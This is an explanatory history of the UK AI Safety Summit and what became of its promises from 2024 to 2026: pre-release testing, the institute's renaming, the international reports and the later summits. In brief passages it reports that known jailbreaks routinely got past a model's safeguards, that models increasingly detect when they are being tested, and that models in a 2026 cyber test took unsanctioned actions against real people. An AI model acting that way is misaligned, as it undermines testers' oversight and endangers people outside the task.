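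Verdicts on the model-access agreement depended on how closely people read the announcement. A Press Association report carried by LBC said technology firms had agreed not to release models until testers had checked their safety, which goes well beyond the published text. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that the three leading developers had already promised Britain "early or priority access" in June, and that Sunak did not explain how the November agreement differed.

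He also did not say what kind of access governments would get. Testers might receive a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and could then study its workings or retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards. Or they might only be able to send it questions through an interface, much as customers do. A model could pass tests run through an interface and still have dangerous abilities that testers with its weights would find. Perrigo called the progress "limited, but meaningful", though on access its limits were clearer than its significance.

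People who wanted binding rules saw the summit as a failure, or at best a beginning. When reporters pressed Sunak on this at the press conference, he said regulation had to be "empirically based" before governments started to legislate. Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow science secretary, replied that Sunak could hardly warn the public about dangers to their way of life and then say he would not rush to act. According to Forrest, Labour promised to introduce binding requirements for companies developing new models.

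The most hostile verdict came from the technology press. UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was hollow and overshadowed by celebrity* called the result "all hollow words and no action" and the worst possible outcome for both British technology companies and AI safety. The commentator argued that the lack of clear rules was harming ordinary people and putting off businesses, which need to know what the law will allow. This challenged one of Sunak's main arguments, that his caution was good for innovation.

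Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, took the risk of extinction very seriously but still told Perrigo that Britain had done "something really phenomenal". He thought such meetings lay the groundwork for policy rather than make it. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, opposed a pause in training larger models but said the industry would have to consider one seriously within about five years.

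The people most concerned about harms AI was already causing liked the summit least. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) that its focus on frontier AI meant "effectively" ignoring an exceptional body of research on AI ethics, regulation and safety. This slightly overstates the problem, because one of the first day's groups had discussed how existing systems affect society. But he also asked why ministers were so reluctant to regulate when researchers already knew the risks of today's AI and had ways to address them. Sunak's usual answer, that nobody can write good laws for something they do not understand, works for future models but is much less convincing for a biased hiring tool.

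Amba Kak, one of the few civil society guests on the second day, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", and warned that if companies set the tone, even new regulation would entrench their power. But she was glad that the agenda had widened late on to include nearer-term risks, and she read the Declaration as recognising that these were connected to the longer-term ones.

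Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society groups at a global meeting were British or American. She added that even those inside could not see how the important decisions were made. Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to London's AI Fringe, a parallel series of talks. By the end of the week, the 11 had agreed on seven recommendations.

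## What became of the summit's promises, 2024 to 2026

### Testing before release

The testing plan started slowly. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that many AI companies had not given testers early access to their most advanced models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules. The November text had left shared standards for later, which gave the companies a convenient reason to wait. The two governments also agreed in April to carry out at least one joint test.

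The British and American AI safety institutes published two joint test reports before the end of 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. They tested both models before release and found that publicly known tricks for getting around Claude's safeguards routinely worked. Google DeepMind later signed a research agreement with the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Much less is public about other companies that joined the testing plan, such as Meta, Mistral AI and xAI.

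Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the AI Security Institute "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but their source for this is the annual report of the institute's own department. They add that 10 other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that several of these use Inspect, the free testing software the institute released in May 2024. Testing also carries risks. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that in July 2026 models in a cybersecurity test took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test, though without causing real-world harm.

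The institute also published a comparison of hacking ability, which found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to 10 months. At Lancaster House, Musk had guessed six to 12 months. The short gap limits what pre-deployment testing can achieve. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, governments may have only about half a year before a model with a similar ability is free to download.

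The voluntary arrangement broke down in September 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get these models either.

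The reason, which came out two days later, was that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior American official, whose explanation began "Because they're American companies". The official said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July, had met President Trump at the United Nations on the day of the launches.

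On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Reuters account, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), does not name a *Telegraph* journalist, so it does not show that Titcomb wrote the story. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two news reports, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before the first report. By 11 October the models launched in September had been out for nearly three weeks, so it was too late to test them before release.

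In 2023 the obvious danger was that a company might change its mind. In this case a foreign government asked the companies to hold back, and no British law required them to do otherwise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri confirm that the institute has no legal power to make anyone share a model, and that only legislation would change this. In November 2023 Labour promised binding requirements for developers, and it has governed since July 2024. Yet in October 2026 officials wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". A British law might have helped, but it would also have left American companies facing conflicting demands from two governments.

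The European Union did pass a binding law, the AI Act. It allows the AI Office in Brussels to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

### From safety to security

The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, who had criticised Sunak's caution while in opposition, announced the change. The institute would focus on serious security risks, such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

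This reversed part of what Sunak had offered his critics, because the institute's first plans had included tests for both bias and manipulation. The institute has continued to research manipulation, and *Science* published its large study of how chatbots persuade people. But it dropped bias from its plans, which mattered more to the campaigners behind the 2023 open letter.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that innovators would "no longer be limited" by safety standards adopted in the name of national security. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, the international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name.

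The institutes' names reflect politics more than their daily work. The British institute still studies loss of control, and by late 2026 it was warning about that risk more strongly than the government had at Bletchley.

### The scientific report

Governments kept their promise of a scientific report better than their other promises. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, just before the next summit, as Britain had promised. The first full edition, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, followed on 29 January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

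The 2025 edition, by 96 experts, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and a market that a few companies control. It therefore covers the harms that officials had left to other forums in 2023 as well as the catastrophic ones. The experts disagreed about loss of control as much as they had before Bletchley. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

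The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but harm may occur while they wait for firm evidence. This is a fairer account of the choice than Sunak gave in 2023, when he said that governments should understand the technology before legislating but said little about the risk of waiting.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models had improved most in mathematics, programming and working on their own, and had become more likely to detect when someone was testing them. If a model behaves differently during a test, testers can miss a dangerous ability, however early they get access. The United States had agreed at Bletchley to support the report but did not support this edition.

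### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, almost three weeks past the six months they had allowed. The ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing plan at Bletchley issued the leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed a second statement. The agenda now covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety.

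Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, made more specific promises than governments had in the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it, which is what Sunak had meant by companies marking their own homework.

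France moved the focus away from safety when it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited its guest list to about 150. Emmanuel Macron announced nearly €110 billion of private investment in French AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector just as it's taking off", and told other leaders not to work with authoritarian regimes on AI. The head of Google, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk was missing out.

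Fifty-eight countries, including France, India and China, signed the Paris summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. In 2023 Liz Truss had doubted whether China would keep to an agreement made at Bletchley. The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, which had hosted the first summit. The British government said the text did not go far enough on global governance or national security. That was a fair criticism, but it applied at least as well to the Declaration Britain had written 15 months earlier.

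Many people who worked on AI safety were disappointed for other reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". Campaigners on the opposite side of the argument had used the same phrase about Bletchley.

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was larger again, with more than 20 heads of state, delegations from over 100 countries and a trade fair with more than 300 exhibitors. One of its seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI". Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a closing declaration, but its measures were voluntary. The wider guest list addressed the complaint that most of the world was missing from Bletchley. Another complaint persisted, as critics pointed out that company heads had a round table with government leaders while unions and human rights groups had nothing equivalent.

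The summits have also become less frequent. Britain had wanted one every six months. Paris came nine months after Seoul, Delhi a year after Paris, and the next is due in Geneva in 2027.

### Sunak's claim in Delhi

Sunak, by then out of office, spoke in Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026), he said Bletchley "began with safety" because there were new risks to avoid. He said he was proud that the leading developers were working with the institute "to test models before they are deployed, ensuring their safety".

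The first part of this was broadly true at the time. Anthropic did not leave the institute out of its pre-release tests until that September, and OpenAI had also given it early access. Sunak did not mention that the companies were free to stop giving access, which became important seven months later.

"Ensuring their safety" goes too far. When Sunak's own government set up the institute, it said the new body would not declare any system safe. Its testers can find and report faults, but the developer decides what to do next. Sunak had also become a senior adviser in October 2025 to Microsoft and to Anthropic, one of the companies he was praising.

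He spent most of the speech on the benefits of AI, with examples from farming, maternal health and teaching. He argued that the countries that "adopt, adopt, adopt" would gain most, and treated safety partly as a way to encourage adoption, since people do not adopt a technology that scares them. He had made a similar case for AI's benefits at the Royal Society in 2023, but had spent far more time on the dangers there.

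### The British position in late 2026

King Charles, who had opened the Bletchley summit by video, held his own meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September 2026. About 30 executives, officials and researchers came, including representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *We will not lose control of our destiny* that the King told them people were anxiously seeking reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls". The delegates discussed whether a shared set of principles could guide the use of AI. The executives made no public commitments. Eight days earlier, news had broken that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers.

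Burnham has tried to turn the same worry into an international agreement. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was citing *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he had asked the institute to publish. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute's two directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months".

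The directors called themselves "highly uncertain" about where this would lead, and Burnham said, as Sunak had, that he did not want to be alarmist. Even so, the official view has changed considerably. Sunak had treated loss of control as a remote possibility, whereas Burnham spoke of a dangerous tipping point. Burnham also had a more immediate reason for concern. A cyber-attack had forced services at the work and pensions department offline the week before, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

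Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, named after the city where he will host their summit. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly;
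- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Like Sunak, Burnham wants independent checking and is relying on voluntary cooperation to get it. He has "asked" companies to be transparent and is offering them the institute's help with evaluations. The institute will publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. The government also promised to pass a cyber security bill with tougher fines and a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks. Its summary of the bill covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, but includes no duty to submit AI models for testing. The latest Budget added £500 million, to be shared between frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

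In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. Both are G20 members and agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but a compact that lets outsiders check developers would commit them to much more. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Burnham's timetable could change dramatically. The Manchester summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham has said that the world cannot wait that long to act.
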